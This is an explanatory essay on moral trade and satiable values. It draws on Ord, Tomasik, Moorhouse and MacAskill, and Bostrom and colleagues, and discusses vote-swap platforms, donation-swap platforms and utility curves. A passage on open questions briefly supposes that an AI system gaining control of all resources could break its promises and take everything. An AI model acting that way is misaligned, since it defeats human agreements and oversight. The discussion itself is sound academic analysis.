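# Moral trade and satiable values: whether people with different values could share the future without agreeing

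## Why a good future might not require agreement on values

*Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) defines moral trade as trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. For example, one friend might change their diet in exchange for the other giving more to charity. Since about 2013, a handful of philosophers and AI researchers have asked whether groups with different values could use such trades to divide the resources of space so that each group gets most of what it wants. The proposal depends on how many resources it takes to satisfy each group's values, not on whether those values are correct. Some values are satiable, meaning that a small, finite amount of resources satisfies them almost fully, while others are better satisfied with every additional star. Groups that differ in this way may be able to share the future without settling their moral disagreement.

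That would matter a lot if the argument cannot be settled. Today, someone who cares only about pleasant experience and someone who also values knowledge and friendship can support much the same policies, because nobody can build a world to an exact specification. A civilization that could design minds to order might be able to. The first person might then fill a galaxy with beings in permanent bliss who know nothing, love nobody and never grow. The second would find almost nothing of value there. So whoever holds power might, with good intentions and great competence, produce a future that many other people would regard as a near-total loss.

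Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay for the research organisation Forethought, give this worry a precise form. They start from a "best feasible future", the kind humanity would reach if things went exceptionally well, at the 99.99th percentile of how well they could go. A near-best future, or eutopia, has at least 90% of that value, and a "mostly-great" future at least 50%. Their "no easy eutopia" claim is that only a narrow range of futures clears even the 50% mark. The percentages have a definite meaning, which comes from gambles. A future is worth less than half as much as eutopia if a coin toss between eutopia and near-term extinction would be better than having that future for certain. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that the result is not intuitive. If they are right, one should hope for a 60–40 gamble between eutopia and extinction over the guarantee of many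 futures that would be wonderful by any present standard. (Hoping for an outcome is not the same as being right to take the risk on other people's behalf, and they keep the two apart.)

The test case is a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people live at any time, all of them very happy, free to live as they like, and at peace, with nature restored on Earth and hardly any suffering among animals or digital minds. But if the value of a civilization grows with the number of flourishing lives in it, even a future this good could be worth billions of times less if it stays in the solar system than if it fills a galaxy, and the people in the smaller one might never notice anything missing.

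*Better Futures* (MacAskill 2025), the collected edition of the series, includes a toy model of how a single flaw can remove most of a future's value. In the model, a future's value is the product of several factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity, each scored between 0 and 1. Six factors with scores of 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 have an average of 0.78, but their product is 0.021. If there are five factors, each drawn independently and uniformly at random, the expected value of the future is one half to the fifth power, or about 0.03. The best future in a thousand scores about 0.48, while a future better than three quarters of the alternatives scores 0.034, about 7% as much.

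The model illustrates the claim more than it supports it. It assumes that the factors are independent, but if a society that gets one of them right tends to get the others right too, great futures are less rare than the model implies. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, an online reply, objects that no factor can fall below zero, so the model can't represent futures that are worse than nothing. A low score also doesn't have to mean a barren future. As a comment in the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* points out, our own world with all the harm and pain removed might achieve only a tiny fraction of what a great future could.

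### Why reflection may not bring people together

Even if a good future is a narrow target, that would be no great obstacle if everyone came to aim at it. Philosophers sometimes hope that different people would come to hold the same values after reflecting under good conditions. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt this for three reasons, which they give in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025). First, much of today's agreement concerns goods that are useful for almost any purpose, such as health, wealth and autonomy. Someone who thinks wellbeing consists in pleasure and someone who thinks it consists in getting what one wants will both pay for hospitals, though neither regards physical health as good in itself. Once technology has supplied these goods, the two may disagree about what to use them for. Second, people have reasons to conform outwardly while they depend on their neighbours.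 The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 under intense pressure from the United States government, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. Third, humanity has so far done very little moral reflection. People whose values are close now could end up far apart after much more reflection, even if their thinking develops in only slightly different directions.

Accepting the same moral theory doesn't guarantee agreement either. Two people who both become classical utilitarians, and so judge a future by its total happiness, still have to agree on what happiness is, which sizes and types of brain (or other physical structure) produce it most efficiently, and which experiences are best, including kinds that no one has ever had. If there are no objective moral facts, nothing obvious would lead them both to the same answers. Very capable AI advisers could correct their factual mistakes and point out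 their inconsistencies, but the two would still start from different intuitions and choose different ways of reflecting on them. If there are objective moral facts, people's beliefs are more likely to converge. But Moorhouse and MacAskill expect that the correct view would then strike most people as alien, and people may refuse to act on it or even to learn it.

This is a plausibility argument, and the comparison with walkers assumes part of its conclusion. Reflection pulls people apart if it resembles a random walk, but it brings them closer if good arguments draw them toward the same place from wherever they start. Christiano (2013), in *Why might the future be good?*, was more hopeful and thought that people's long-term values would not scatter very widely on reflection. He guessed that a mixture of humanity's long-term interests would be "perhaps a factor of 10, probably not a factor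 of 1000" worse than his own values, by his own lights. But his guess already assumes that the bargaining goes well, and a tenth is still far below the 50% needed for a future to count as mostly great. So even someone much more optimistic about convergence than Moorhouse and MacAskill could still need something besides convergence to expect a mostly great future.

### Dividing instead of agreeing

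The simplest alternative to agreement is to divide up space. Suppose most people would be content with something like the common-sense utopia, and a smaller group are total utilitarians, who want as much wellbeing as the universe can hold. The majority could build its utopia in the Milky Way, while the utilitarians take every other galaxy that a civilization from Earth can reach. Moorhouse and MacAskill, who give this example, conclude that each group would get a future very close to the best it could have had. MacAskill's newsletter summary of the essay, *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, gives a smaller version in which environmentalists keep the Earth and the utilitarians go to distant galaxies.

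The parties are dividing cosmic resources, meaning the matter and energy that a civilization starting from Earth could reach and use. The Milky Way is a very small part of these. *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (Tomasik, 2013) gives it perhaps 100 to 400 billion stars, compared with about 200 trillion in the Virgo Supercluster, the region of galaxies 110 million light-years across that contains it. On these figures, even if the supercluster were all there was to share, the utilitarians would give up only 0.05% to 0.2% of the stars by leaving the Milky Way to the others. The supercluster is itself a small part of the universe.

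A graph makes the arithmetic easier to follow. The horizontal axis shows a group's resources, and the vertical axis shows how good things can get, by that group's values, when it makes the best use of them. The common-sense majority's curve climbs steeply and has almost levelled off at one galaxy. The utilitarians' curve is close to a straight line, so losing 0.2% of the resources means losing 0.2% of the value. Each group gives up the resources it can best spare. If both curves were straight lines, no such easy concession would exist, because a group that gave the other any share of the resources would lose the same share of the value it hoped for.

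We need two more standard notions from economics to say when a division counts as a success. A Pareto improvement is a change that is better by at least one party's values and worse by nobody's. The default point is what each party gets if they make no agreement, and a party acting freely will refuse any deal that leaves it worse off than that. Ord plots the possible outcomes on a chart with one party's valuation on each axis. The deals worth discussing are above and to the right of the default point.

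In Tomasik's main example, deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems with all the suffering they contain, and animal welfarists want to end that suffering even if it means losing most wild habitats. The two sides are racing to build the first artificial general intelligence, which in this scenario lets the winner impose its values on everything within reach. Each side has an even chance of winning, and the outcome is worth 100 to the winner and 0 to the loser, so fighting on has an expected value of 50 for each. This is the default point. Under a compromise, the welfarists would remove 60% of the suffering animals, choosing those the ecologists care least about (such as insects that no larger animal depends on), while keeping some of every species and adding lifelike robots that do not suffer. Tomasik guesses that the ecologists would rate this about 60% as good as victory, so both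 sides would get 60 for certain instead of an expected 50.

The same deal can fail if the parties expect a different outcome without it. If the ecologists had a 70% chance of winning the race, fighting would be worth 70 to them, so they would turn down 60. The welfarists would be even more eager to sign, because their expected value from fighting would be only 30. Tomasik accepts that such compromises reflect power rather than fairness, and sees no way around this. His 60 is also an improvement only while the parties don't know who will win, because the winner can have 100 once the race is over.

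### How the idea developed

The idea of moral trade is older than the literature on it. Tomasik quotes a 2008 proposal by Ord that charities on opposite sides of the gun control or abortion debate should cancel out part of their spending and give that money to a cause both support. In a February 2013 post, Christiano applied the thinking to the far future and separated two reasons for hope. People pursuing their own interests might bargain their way to a world that is good to live in, or some people might hold altruistic values and use their influence to act on them. Christiano expected the second to account for most of the value, even if altruists controlled only 1% of the resources. In an essay that July, Tomasik noted that space is easiest to divide before the first self-replicating probes leave, since a message from the edge of the supercluster takes 55 million years to reach its centre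 and nobody there could readily check whether distant regions were keeping a bargain.

Ord's 2015 article brought the subject into academic ethics and gave it its name. He noted that economists already count moral preferences among the preferences that people trade on, but that strikingly little such trade takes place. Meanwhile, the allocation of resources was becoming a question for AI policy. In *Policy Desiderata in the Development of Machine Superintelligence*, first written in 2016, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn asked what governments and companies should give extra weight to if machines come to exceed human intelligence. They grouped their answers in the later version, *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (2020), under efficiency, allocation, population and process.

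The Forethought essays of August 2025 combined these ideas with the claim that great futures are a narrow target. Moorhouse and MacAskill also argued that AI might remove some of the ordinary obstacles to moral trade. Superintelligent systems could make unbreakable contracts and could search with very little effort for bargains that people would never have found. MacAskill had earlier estimated that, if humanity survives, the expected value of the future is less than 1% of what it could be. These arguments raised his estimate to nearly 10%, and after closer study he revised it to 5% to 10%, excluding the risk of suffering on an astronomical scale. He considers partial agreement combined with trade the most likely route to a near-best future, though he clearly does not consider it likely.

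His caution comes from three open questions, which determine whether compromise can replace agreement. The first is whether people's wants level off. The Milky Way bargain needs one side whose wants do, but very rich people who have already met such wants may turn to others that never level off, such as collecting galaxies. The second is whether bargaining creates more value than it destroys. A group that can bind itself to a promise can also bind itself to a threat, for example to mistreat animals on a huge scale unless those who care about animals hand over resources, and some of these threats might be carried out. The third is whether the powerful keep their promises. A person, state or AI system that ends up able to decide how all resources are used, without anyone else's consent, is in the position of Tomasik's winner, who promised to settle for 60 and can now take 100.

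## Moral trade: what it is and when it is possible

Two friends can make a moral trade today, and two groups that divided up galaxies would be doing the same thing on a vast scale. Ord calls a trade moral if it depends on a difference in the parties' moral views, and regular if it doesn't. A moral trade is pure if both parties think the result is morally better, and mixed otherwise. If a vegetarian pays a stranger to stop eating meat, for example, the trade is mixed, because the vegetarian gets what they see as a moral improvement and the stranger gets money.

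A trade isn't a moral trade just because both parties approve of the result on moral grounds. Suppose the directors of two charities swap a car for a website redesign. Each may think the swap makes the world better, and they may hold different moral views. But the swap only required one charity to need a car and the other a website. The directors could have made it even if they had agreed about everything, so Ord counts it as regular trade. He does count trades between people who hold the same moral theory as moral trade, if the theory gives them different aims. For example, Mary and Susan may both believe that people should put their own families first, which gives each of them a different family to favor.

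*Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?* (Pelc 2025), an early draft by an Oxford political scientist, defines moral trade more narrowly, as trade in which each party would rather the other shared their values. Pelc gives the example of two colleagues, one Jewish and one Christian, who cover each other's shifts on their holy days. This seems to count as moral trade under Ord's wording, since a difference in religious duties makes the swap possible, but under Pelc's definition it is regular trade, because neither colleague minds how the other worships and both benefit from the difference.

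Under Pelc's criterion, people who make a moral trade would each have preferred the other side to come round, so trade gives them only part of what agreement would. He describes one special case in which trade does just as well, where each person cares about only one issue, nobody else minds about that issue either way, and there are no transaction costs. Each person can then get everyone else's full cooperation on their own issue by offering the same in return. Pelc thinks political polarisation takes societies further from this case, because as views on separate questions line up behind two parties, it becomes harder to find an issue that matters a lot to one side and very little to the other.

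### Two worked cases

Ord's first case is a deal between two friends. Victoria is a vegetarian because of the suffering in the modern meat industry, and she gives about $100 a year to charities that fight poverty. Paul gives 10% of his income to such charities. He eats meat because it is a bit more convenient, and he doesn't think animals matter morally. They agree that Victoria will start giving 1% of her income to fight global poverty and Paul will become a vegetarian. Either can end the arrangement at any time, and once a year they ask each other how well they are keeping to it.

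In return for a small inconvenience, Paul gets several hundred dollars a year donated to the cause he cares about most. Victoria roughly doubles her effect on animal suffering, because there are now two vegetarians instead of one. She also cares about poverty, but not enough to give 1% of her income for that reason alone.

Rebecca and Christopher disagree more sharply. She is about to give $1,000 to a gun rights charity that is fighting a bill in Congress, and he is about to give $1,000 to a gun control charity that supports it. If the charities are equally effective, the two gifts cancel out. A colleague suggests that they both give the money to Oxfam instead, which they both think is a good charity. The bill's chances stay the same, and Oxfam gets $2,000. The gifts don't have to match. If Christopher had planned to give $10,000, they could each redirect $1,000 to Oxfam, and he could still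 give the other $9,000 to gun control.

People tend to think their own side's campaigners are better, and a footnote covers this complication. Suppose Rebecca and Christopher each believe their own charity is twice as effective as the other's. Rebecca then thinks Christopher's $1,000 undoes only half the work of hers, so the two gifts together are worth $500 to her cause. If they trade, Oxfam gets $2,000 instead. She should accept if she thinks a dollar to Oxfam is more than a quarter as good as a dollar to gun rights, and the same calculation applies to Christopher and gun control.

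More generally, if each person thinks their own side is *k* times as effective as the other, each should take the deal if a dollar to Oxfam does more than ½(1 − 1/*k*) times as much good as a dollar to their own campaign. This threshold is zero when *k* is 1 and a quarter when *k* is 2, and it never exceeds a half. So even someone who thinks the other side's money achieves nothing should take the deal if a dollar to Oxfam does more than half as much good as a dollar to their own campaign.

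### How a deal can appear where there was none

Each point on Ord's chart of the two parties' valuations represents something they could do, separately or together. The points cluster around a rising diagonal if the parties' views mostly agree and around a falling one if they conflict. An option is Pareto optimal if no other option is better by one party's values and at least as good by the other's. Some Pareto optimal options are still unavailable because one party prefers the default point. The parties' choice among the rest depends on how they bargain, and Ord warns that the bargaining may lose them a considerable part of the possible gain.

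Sometimes no option is better than the default for both parties. For example, two people plan to spend a Sunday afternoon on their own projects. They would achieve much more by working together on one project, but each thinks the other's project is less valuable, so each would consider joining it slightly worse than working alone.

Suppose two people each value working alone at 10, teaming up on their own project at 16, and teaming up on the other's project at 8. Neither will join the other's project, since 8 is less than 10. But if they toss a coin to choose the project, each has an even chance of 16 or 8, which is worth 12 on average. Any lottery that gives each of them between a 25% and a 75% chance of winning is also better for both than working alone. If the same choice came up every week, they could take turns instead.

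They could also use a side payment. The person whose project they choose might redirect some donations to a charity the other prefers. If the giver loses 2 points by this and the other person gains 5, the scores become 14 and 13, which both prefer to the coin toss. The payment does better because it gives 5 points for every 2 it takes, while the lottery can only move points between them one for one. Side payments also beat lotteries in Ord's diagram.

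Each person compares the deal only with their own default, so nobody has to know whether 12 points on Rebecca's view is as much as 12 on Christopher's. Without a common scale, though, Ord sees no clear way to add up the gains from moral trade across a society.

### What different moral theories allow

Moral trade is easiest for consequentialists, who judge acts by their results. Most of them don't mind who brings about a good outcome, so Victoria can count the animals that Paul spares just as she counts those she spares herself.

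Deontologists hold that some acts are duties or are forbidden, whatever the results. They can't agree to do something forbidden, but none of Ord's cases requires that. A deontological vegetarian might think it far more important to avoid meat herself than to get Paul to avoid it. Ord replies that if she objects to meat because of the suffering, she should still see some value in Paul causing less of it. Motives are a harder problem, because a gift to the poor may have no moral worth if the giver makes it only to keep a bargain. Ord answers that the other party's success in bringing about the gift may still have worth, and that a theory would be strange if it implied that nothing is better when poor people get help. Societies also use the threat of prison to deter murder, without waiting for potential murderers to develop better motives.

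Deontologists may even be the best people to trade with. Someone who thinks it is wrong to break a promise has a reason to keep a deal that nobody can enforce, while under most forms of consequentialism, breaking it could be right.

Virtue ethicists care about character, and Paul isn't obviously being compassionate if he gives up meat because Victoria offers him something in return. Ord replies with Aristotle's view that people become just by doing just things, at first for the wrong reasons. In the same way, a few years without meat might make Paul more compassionate. This is a claim about psychology, and Ord offers no evidence for it beyond Aristotle's authority. If it is true, it also creates a problem for Victoria, because she would at some point be compensating Paul for doing what he now wants to do anyway.

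### Factual and counterfactual trust

Ord thinks the main practical obstacle to moral trade is a lack of trust, and he distinguishes two kinds of trust. Factual trust is confidence that the other person is doing what they promised. Someone who buys apples can look at them, but Paul's side of the bargain is years of meals that Victoria mostly won't see.

In Pelc's model of a donation swap, a Democrat and a Republican each have $100, which they can give either to their party or to public parks. Each values a dollar to their own party at 1 point, a dollar to the other party at −1 and a dollar to the parks at 0.5. If both give to their parties, each scores 0. If both give to the parks, each scores 100. But if they agree to give to the parks and one gives to their party instead, the cheater scores 150 and the other scores −50. Each does better by cheating, whatever the other does, so this is a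 prisoner's dilemma. In this model, stronger partisanship doesn't change what each scores when both keep the deal, but it increases the gain from cheating.

Moral trade can use the same safeguards against cheating as regular trade. Victoria and Paul can check on each other from time to time and call off the deal if one of them has stopped, which gives both a reason to keep going. Strangers can put money into escrow, where a third party holds it and anyone who cheats loses it. A large enough deposit can deter cheating even when the chance of detection is low. No court will order Paul to eat vegetables, but a court could make him pay for backing out, as contract law does with actors who back out of films.

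Counterfactual trust is confidence that the other person wouldn't have done the same thing without the deal. If Paul was about to become a vegetarian anyway, Victoria gets nothing for her side of the deal. Contract law can't help, because Paul has kept every term of the agreement. There is no record of what he would have eaten without it, and he may not know himself. The problem is worse in long-running deals, since it is hard to say what anyone would have been doing in ten years' time. Ord expects it to be smallest in deals that last a year or so, between friends or people with a reputation for honesty.

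In *Counterfactual Trust* (2014), a blog post responding to a talk by Ord, Kaufman points out that this question seldom comes up in ordinary buying and selling, where nobody wonders whether the shop would have given them the milk for free. When it does come up, it nearly always involves extortion. Suppose a homeowner asks a neighbour for money in return for not building a second storey that would block the neighbour's view of the sea. If the homeowner really wants the storey, but less than the neighbour wants the view, the payment makes both of them better off. But the neighbour has no good way to tell whether the homeowner really wants the storey or invented the plan to get the money. Similarly, in a busy market for vegetarianism, some people might eat meat just to sell a promise to stop.

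Ord accepts that such incentives could use up a large part of the gains in some areas. He doesn't think they could make moral trade harmful on balance, because people would stop making offers if they strongly believed the offers made things worse. This argument doesn't rule out harm, because one offer may do some good by the buyer's values even while thousands of such offers together encourage people to take up the habit. A buyer who understood this could still have a reason to make one more offer.

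Donors already face a mild form of the problem. When a charity says it can save a life for a certain sum, it is making a claim about what would happen without the donation. Kaufman thinks good evaluators can mostly deal with this by checking how effective a charity's programmes are and whether it still needs the money.

### Real attempts

Some moral trades are routine. A senator who holds the balance of power may support several government bills in exchange for the policy they care about most. In 1987, Conservation International, an environmental charity, bought $650,000 of Bolivia's debt at a discount, and in return Bolivia established protected areas in the Amazon. According to Pelc, there have been more than 140 such debt-for-nature swaps since then. Attempts to set up markets for moral trade between private citizens have been less successful.

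The first moral trade services to attract many users arranged vote swaps. Almost every American state gives all its electoral votes to the candidate who comes first in that state. In the close presidential election of 2000, supporters of Ralph Nader of the Green Party who preferred Al Gore to George W. Bush risked helping Bush win if they voted for Nader in a swing state. But Nader needed 5% of the national vote for his party to qualify for federal funding. A Nader supporter in Florida could therefore agree to vote for Gore if a Gore supporter in Massachusetts, where Gore was safe, voted for Nader. Nader's national total would stay the same, and Gore would gain a vote in a state where it might affect the result.

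One website, voteswap2000.com, opened on October 26 and matched 5,041 people. Four days later, California's secretary of state threatened its owners with prosecution, and they switched off the matching system. In *Porter v. Bowen* (2007), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that the threat had violated the First Amendment. The judges distinguished vote swapping from vote buying because a swapper makes no private profit and gains only a slightly better chance of the election result they want. They accepted that the state had a real interest in preventing fraud, but there was no evidence of any, and shutting down the matching went further than preventing fraud required.

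The ruling settled whether such sites were legal, but they were still open to abuse. Ballots are secret, so nobody knows how many of the 5,041 kept their promises. A person with several email addresses could have traded the same vote many times. A Nader supporter who had already decided to vote for Gore could have obtained a vote for Nader without changing their own plans. Sites such as VotePair, which served the same purpose in the elections of 2000 and 2004, have since closed.

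For the 2012 election, tax law professor Eric Zolt and a colleague tried to launch Repledge, a market for deals like Rebecca and Christopher's. Members would pledge money to a presidential candidate and name a charity to receive it if supporters of the opponent pledged the same amount. The Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces campaign finance law, split 3–3 on whether this was legal, and the site came down. Ord's article ends the story there, but a month after it appeared, the commission approved a new request from Repledge. In an example from the FEC's *Advisory Opinion 2015-08* (2015), members pledge $1,000 to one candidate and $700 to the other, so $1,400 goes to charity and the first candidate gets the remaining $300. The company would have put a hold on each member's credit card, and members couldn't have withdrawn their pledges, which would have almost completely solved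 the problem of factual trust.

Repledge still never ran. Pelc attributes this to a lack of funds and reports the founder's estimate that the platform would have cost $2 million in 2012, mostly for a payment system. Neyman gives a different account in *Getting money out of politics and into charity*, an October 2020 proposal for a successor. The founders told him that the main obstacle was legal, because the parties would lose money and would very likely sue despite the FEC's ruling. By then, the founders estimated the cost at about $250,000.

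Neyman's project, Pact, had trouble finding donors. Neyman reported in *Status update* in April 2021 that about 2,000 emails to past campaign donors had produced five survey responses, all from Democrats. Three of the five were interested, but only one also wanted to hear from Pact when it was ready to take money. By the team's rough calculation, Pact needed one such person for every 400 emails. The Double Impact Project later revived the idea. It pools Republican and Democratic donations and sends the matched money to charity, according to *Thoughts on the Double Impact Project*, a post discussed in April 2025.

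All these platforms are open to a failure of counterfactual trust that a hold on a credit card can't prevent. Suppose someone who would have given $100 to charity anyway pledges it to whichever party has the smaller pool, say the Republicans. The pledge cancels $100 from a sincere Democrat. Charities receive $200, the Democratic candidate loses $100, and the Republican loses nothing, because that money was never going to the Republican. Neyman considered sending half of every pledge to the candidate regardless, which would deter people who care only about charity but also halve what charities could receive.

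In surveys, people are far more willing. Pelc asked 2,244 Americans in 2024 to imagine that they and another person each planned to give $100 to opposing causes, and that a friend suggested they both give to a charity such as a children's hospital instead. When the causes were political parties, 86% accepted, compared with 73% when they were the two sides of the abortion debate. In the last days of that year's presidential campaign, he offered a similar deal to 2,139 Democrats and Republicans, with public parks as the compromise, and 83% accepted, including 88% of moderate partisans and 78% of strong ones.

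Moral theory made less difference than one might expect. Most people in the first survey leaned toward deontology on Pelc's questionnaire, and most of them took the deal. The link between consequentialism and openness to trading was significant only at the 10% level in the first survey, and the second showed no sign of it, although Pelc's introduction says that consequentialists were significantly more open. The most common reason for hesitating in the first survey was doubt that Taylor would keep the bargain, which 27% chose for the party deal and 23% for the abortion deal. Far fewer felt that they would be betraying their beliefs.

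No money changed hands in these surveys, and the question stated that Taylor intended to give. Respondents had little reason to ask whether Taylor would have given the money without the deal, so the surveys don't measure how much that doubt would put people off. The response to Neyman's emails isn't directly comparable, because people ignore most unsolicited email whatever it offers. Even so, the gap between 86% and one person in 2,000 suggests that approval in a survey is a poor guide to how many people would sign up.

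### Outsiders and the moral truth

A moral trade that both parties consider an improvement may still make things worse in the view of outsiders. Someone who believes that foreign aid does harm would be sorry to see Rebecca and Christopher send $2,000 to Oxfam. Economists call such effects on outsiders externalities, and Ord accepts that moral trade can have bad ones. He thinks they would be very unlikely to outweigh the benefits if people of all views took part, especially since many trades also please outsiders, as Paul's new diet gives every other vegetarian reason to be glad.

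That answer works best for outsiders who could make trades of their own. Animals and future generations can't, so they depend on people who care about them and have something to offer. Animals had no part in Tomasik's compromise between deep ecologists and animal welfarists, which leaves 40% of the suffering animals in place.

If there is an objectively correct moral view, a trade could also please both parties but make things worse by that view, which perhaps nobody holds. Ord thinks this is generally unlikely, because people's moral views probably cluster near the truth, so changes that improve the world by those views are more likely than not to improve it by the correct one. If people's views pointed systematically away from the truth, moral education and strength of will would make things worse too, and it would be odd to blame only moral trade.

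This is a fairly modest defence, because it only puts moral trade on par with every other way of acting on moral beliefs. It also assumes that the moral truth is close to what people already think, whereas Moorhouse and MacAskill expect the correct view, if there is one, to seem alien to most people. In that case, two groups could divide the galaxies in a way that fully satisfied both and still lose almost everything of value.

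## Satiable, bounded and linear values

Five simple curves describe most of the ways that value, as a group judges it, can rise with the resources the group controls. In each formula, *x* is the amount of resources.

A threshold, min(*x*, *T*), rises in a straight line up to *T* and is flat from then on. A family of four that wants one vaccine dose each, for example, gains nothing from a fifth. A saturating curve, 1 − exp(−*x*/*k*), never goes completely flat, but each further *k* of resources closes about 63% of the remaining gap to its upper limit. Proofreading can follow this pattern, with the first hour catching 63% of the errors in a manuscript and the second catching 63% of those that are left.

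With a logarithm, ln(1 + *x*), each doubling of *x* adds about the same value once *x* is large. Economists often model the benefit of income this way, so that a rise from $20,000 to $40,000 is worth as much as one from $40,000 to $80,000. With a square root, √*x*, four times the resources give twice the value. A poll's precision grows this way with the number of people interviewed. A linear function has no diminishing returns, so a donor who pays for cataract operations at a fixed price can restore the sight of twice as many people with twice the money.

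Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that a civilization from Earth could affect 20 billion galaxies. The table uses 10 billion to simplify the arithmetic, which hardly changes the percentages. Having nothing counts as 0% of the achievable value, and using all 10 billion galaxies counts as 100%. *T* and *k* are both one galaxy.

| Curve | Value of *x* galaxies | Galaxies that give 99% of achievable value | Value from 1% of the galaxies | Value from half the galaxies |
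|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | min(*x*, 1) | about 1 | 100% | 100% |
| Saturating curve | 1 − exp(−*x*) | about 4.6 | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| Logarithm | ln(1 + *x*) | 7.9 billion (79%) | 80% | 97% |
| Square root | √*x* | 9.8 billion (98%) | 10% | 71% |
| Straight line | *x* | 9.9 billion (99%) | 1% | 50% |

Every curve except the straight line has diminishing returns, but only the threshold and the saturating curve describe satiable values. On the square root curve, the last galaxy adds about one two-hundred-thousandth as much value as the first, but someone with this curve still needs nearly all of them because there are so many galaxies that their small additions make up most of the value.

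Whether logarithmic values count as satiable depends on how much of the possible value is required. A group with such values would get 80% of that value from 1% of the galaxies, and 50% from just 100,000 galaxies, or one in every 100,000. That 50% would be enough for what Moorhouse and MacAskill call a mostly great future, but a near-best one would take a tenth of all the galaxies.

The share of resources needed also depends on the scale at which the logarithm starts to bend. If it starts to bend at one star instead of one galaxy, and each galaxy has 100 billion stars, then reaching 99% of the value takes 62% of the resources. If it starts to bend only at a billion galaxies, reaching 99% of the value takes 97% of the resources.

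### Where the term comes from

Bostrom and colleagues use the term "resource-satiable" in the 2018 version of their policy paper, in a passage about the enormous wealth that advanced AI might create. They imagine an economy in which 5% of output would give everyone on Earth a basic income of $40,000 a year. For the 2018 population, the world economy would have to grow to 50 to 75 times its 2018 size, or double about six times. They conclude that after such growth, a small fraction of output could almost fully satisfy many values that have diminishing returns. This is true of values that follow a threshold with a low enough *T* or a saturating curve with a low enough *k*, but not of values that follow a square root.

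Apart from the shape of the curve, they require that the values they want a rich society to satisfy have at least a little support, face no direct opposition, and compete with more popular values only for resources. In one of their examples, a social planner cares mostly about people who want to eat meat and a little about animals. While the economy is small, the planner allows factory farming because it makes meat cheaper. As the economy grows, a planner with any concern for animals, however small, eventually discourages it. But if some people wanted the animals to suffer, no amount of growth would resolve the conflict.

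### Ceilings that are hard to reach

A bounded value has an upper limit, but approaching that limit may take a vast amount of resources. Suppose a value follows the saturating curve with *k* at 10 billion galaxies instead of one. A civilization that used every galaxy would then get only 63% of the way to the limit, and it would need 98% of the galaxies to get 99% of the value it could achieve. In a negotiation over galaxies, someone with this value would behave almost exactly as if it were linear, and someone whose value had a threshold at 10 billion galaxies would behave exactly as if it were linear.

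A value can also be satiable without having an upper bound. One example is min(*x*, 1) + *x*/10¹², where *x* is the number of galaxies. The second term grows forever, but 10 billion galaxies bring the total to only 1.01, so the first galaxy gives about 99% of the value achievable with all of them. If the second term were a hundred times larger, the first galaxy would give only about half.

*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a Forethought paper on how to improve the long-term future, discusses a similar formula, which economists call quasilinear utility: *U* = *f*(*x*) + *g*(*y*). Here *x* is what a person spends on themselves, *y* is what they spend on moral goods, *f* has diminishing returns, and *g* is roughly linear. Once *f* has almost levelled off, all further spending should go to moral goods, even if the person cares about them very little. This can make someone look greedier than they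 are. A person with the 1.01 formula would want every galaxy and would spend all but one of them on the linear part of their values, though all those galaxies together would add only 1% to the value they get from the first.

### Attitudes to gambles

The last column of the table also shows how each person would treat a gamble. Suppose someone controls 5 billion galaxies and can stake them all for a chance to control all 10 billion. A person with linear values thinks the stake is worth half the prize, so they are indifferent at even odds. A person with a square root curve wants at least a 71% chance of winning, and a person with a logarithmic curve wants at least 97%. Someone with satiable values already has nearly everything they want, so they would refuse unless they were practically certain to win.

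The match arises because Moorhouse and MacAskill derive their percentages of value from gambles. They consider only moral views that can compare any two prospects and obey the other standard axioms of expected utility theory, such as transitivity (if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C). Each such view has just one value function, apart from the choice of a zero point and a unit.

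A person with satiable values who is still below their threshold may gamble as readily as someone with linear values. Suppose they have half a galaxy, and their values are linear up to a threshold of one galaxy. An even chance of doubling what they have or losing it all is then worth exactly as much to them as keeping it. A person with linear values may refuse on principle a gamble that they judge to be better than keeping what they have.

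Bostrom and colleagues expect most people to be risk-averse about power as well as money. They think most would prefer certain power over one life, their own, to a 10% chance of power over ten lives and a 90% chance of none. The expected number of lives is the same, so someone who valued power linearly would be indifferent. Because of this aversion to risk, they argue for an insurance-like scheme to share some of the gains from advanced AI, agreed before anyone knows who will receive them.

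### Testing the definitions

A wish for a good family life seems satiable if it means having a home, reasonable health and time together, since a second galaxy wouldn't improve any of these. But if the wish is for the family to stay together for as long as possible, more energy allows more years, and the value could increase linearly with resources.

Total utilitarianism is the standard example of a linear view, and it stays linear even if each individual is easy to satisfy. Once everyone in one galaxy is as happy as they can be, a second galaxy can hold a second population. Moorhouse and MacAskill note, however, that a total utilitarian who thought infinite value might be possible could try to maximise the chance of creating it. Such a utilitarian would start with the most promising methods, so each further galaxy would add less to that chance than the one before. This might make them less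 eager for more galaxies, but they would still need to devote the resources they had to a very specific and unusual project.

A wish for endless bliss is selfish but not satiable, because every extra galaxy can power more years of it. But if each year matters 1% less to the person than the year before, the wish becomes satiable. All of eternity is then worth only as much as 100 years at full weight, and the first 460 years or so provide 99% of that value.

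Average utilitarianism judges a population by its average wellbeing, including that of everyone who already exists or has ever lived, so the number of excellent lives it needs depends on how many other lives it counts. If there are *B* such lives, adding *n* excellent ones moves the average *n*/(*n* + *B*) of the way to excellent, and getting 99% of the way takes 99 times *B*. Roughly 100 billion people have lived so far, so this means about 10 trillion excellent lives, or at most 100 for each star in the Milky Way. An average utilitarian who counts only human beings is therefore satiable, but one who also counts the inhabitants of billions of distant alien galaxies is practically linear, because *n*/(*n* + *B*) is almost a straight line when *B* is enormous. If a life can keep getting better as it gets longer, the average utilitarian will also want a few people to have immense lifespans,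 and will be able to use every galaxy for that.

Whether a wish that nobody anywhere be tortured is satisfied depends on what everyone does, rather than on how many resources the person with the wish controls. If nobody wants to torture anyone, satisfying the wish takes no resources. If the owner of one galaxy out of ten billion does, a person who controls all the others still hasn't got what they wanted. They need a rule that binds everyone, which might take few resources to enforce. But even though the wish may take few resources to satisfy, it fails Bostrom and colleagues' condition as soon as someone opposes it directly. A slightly different wish, for as little torture as possible, could be linear in the number of galaxies that one can keep free of it.

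### The case for a ceiling on moral value

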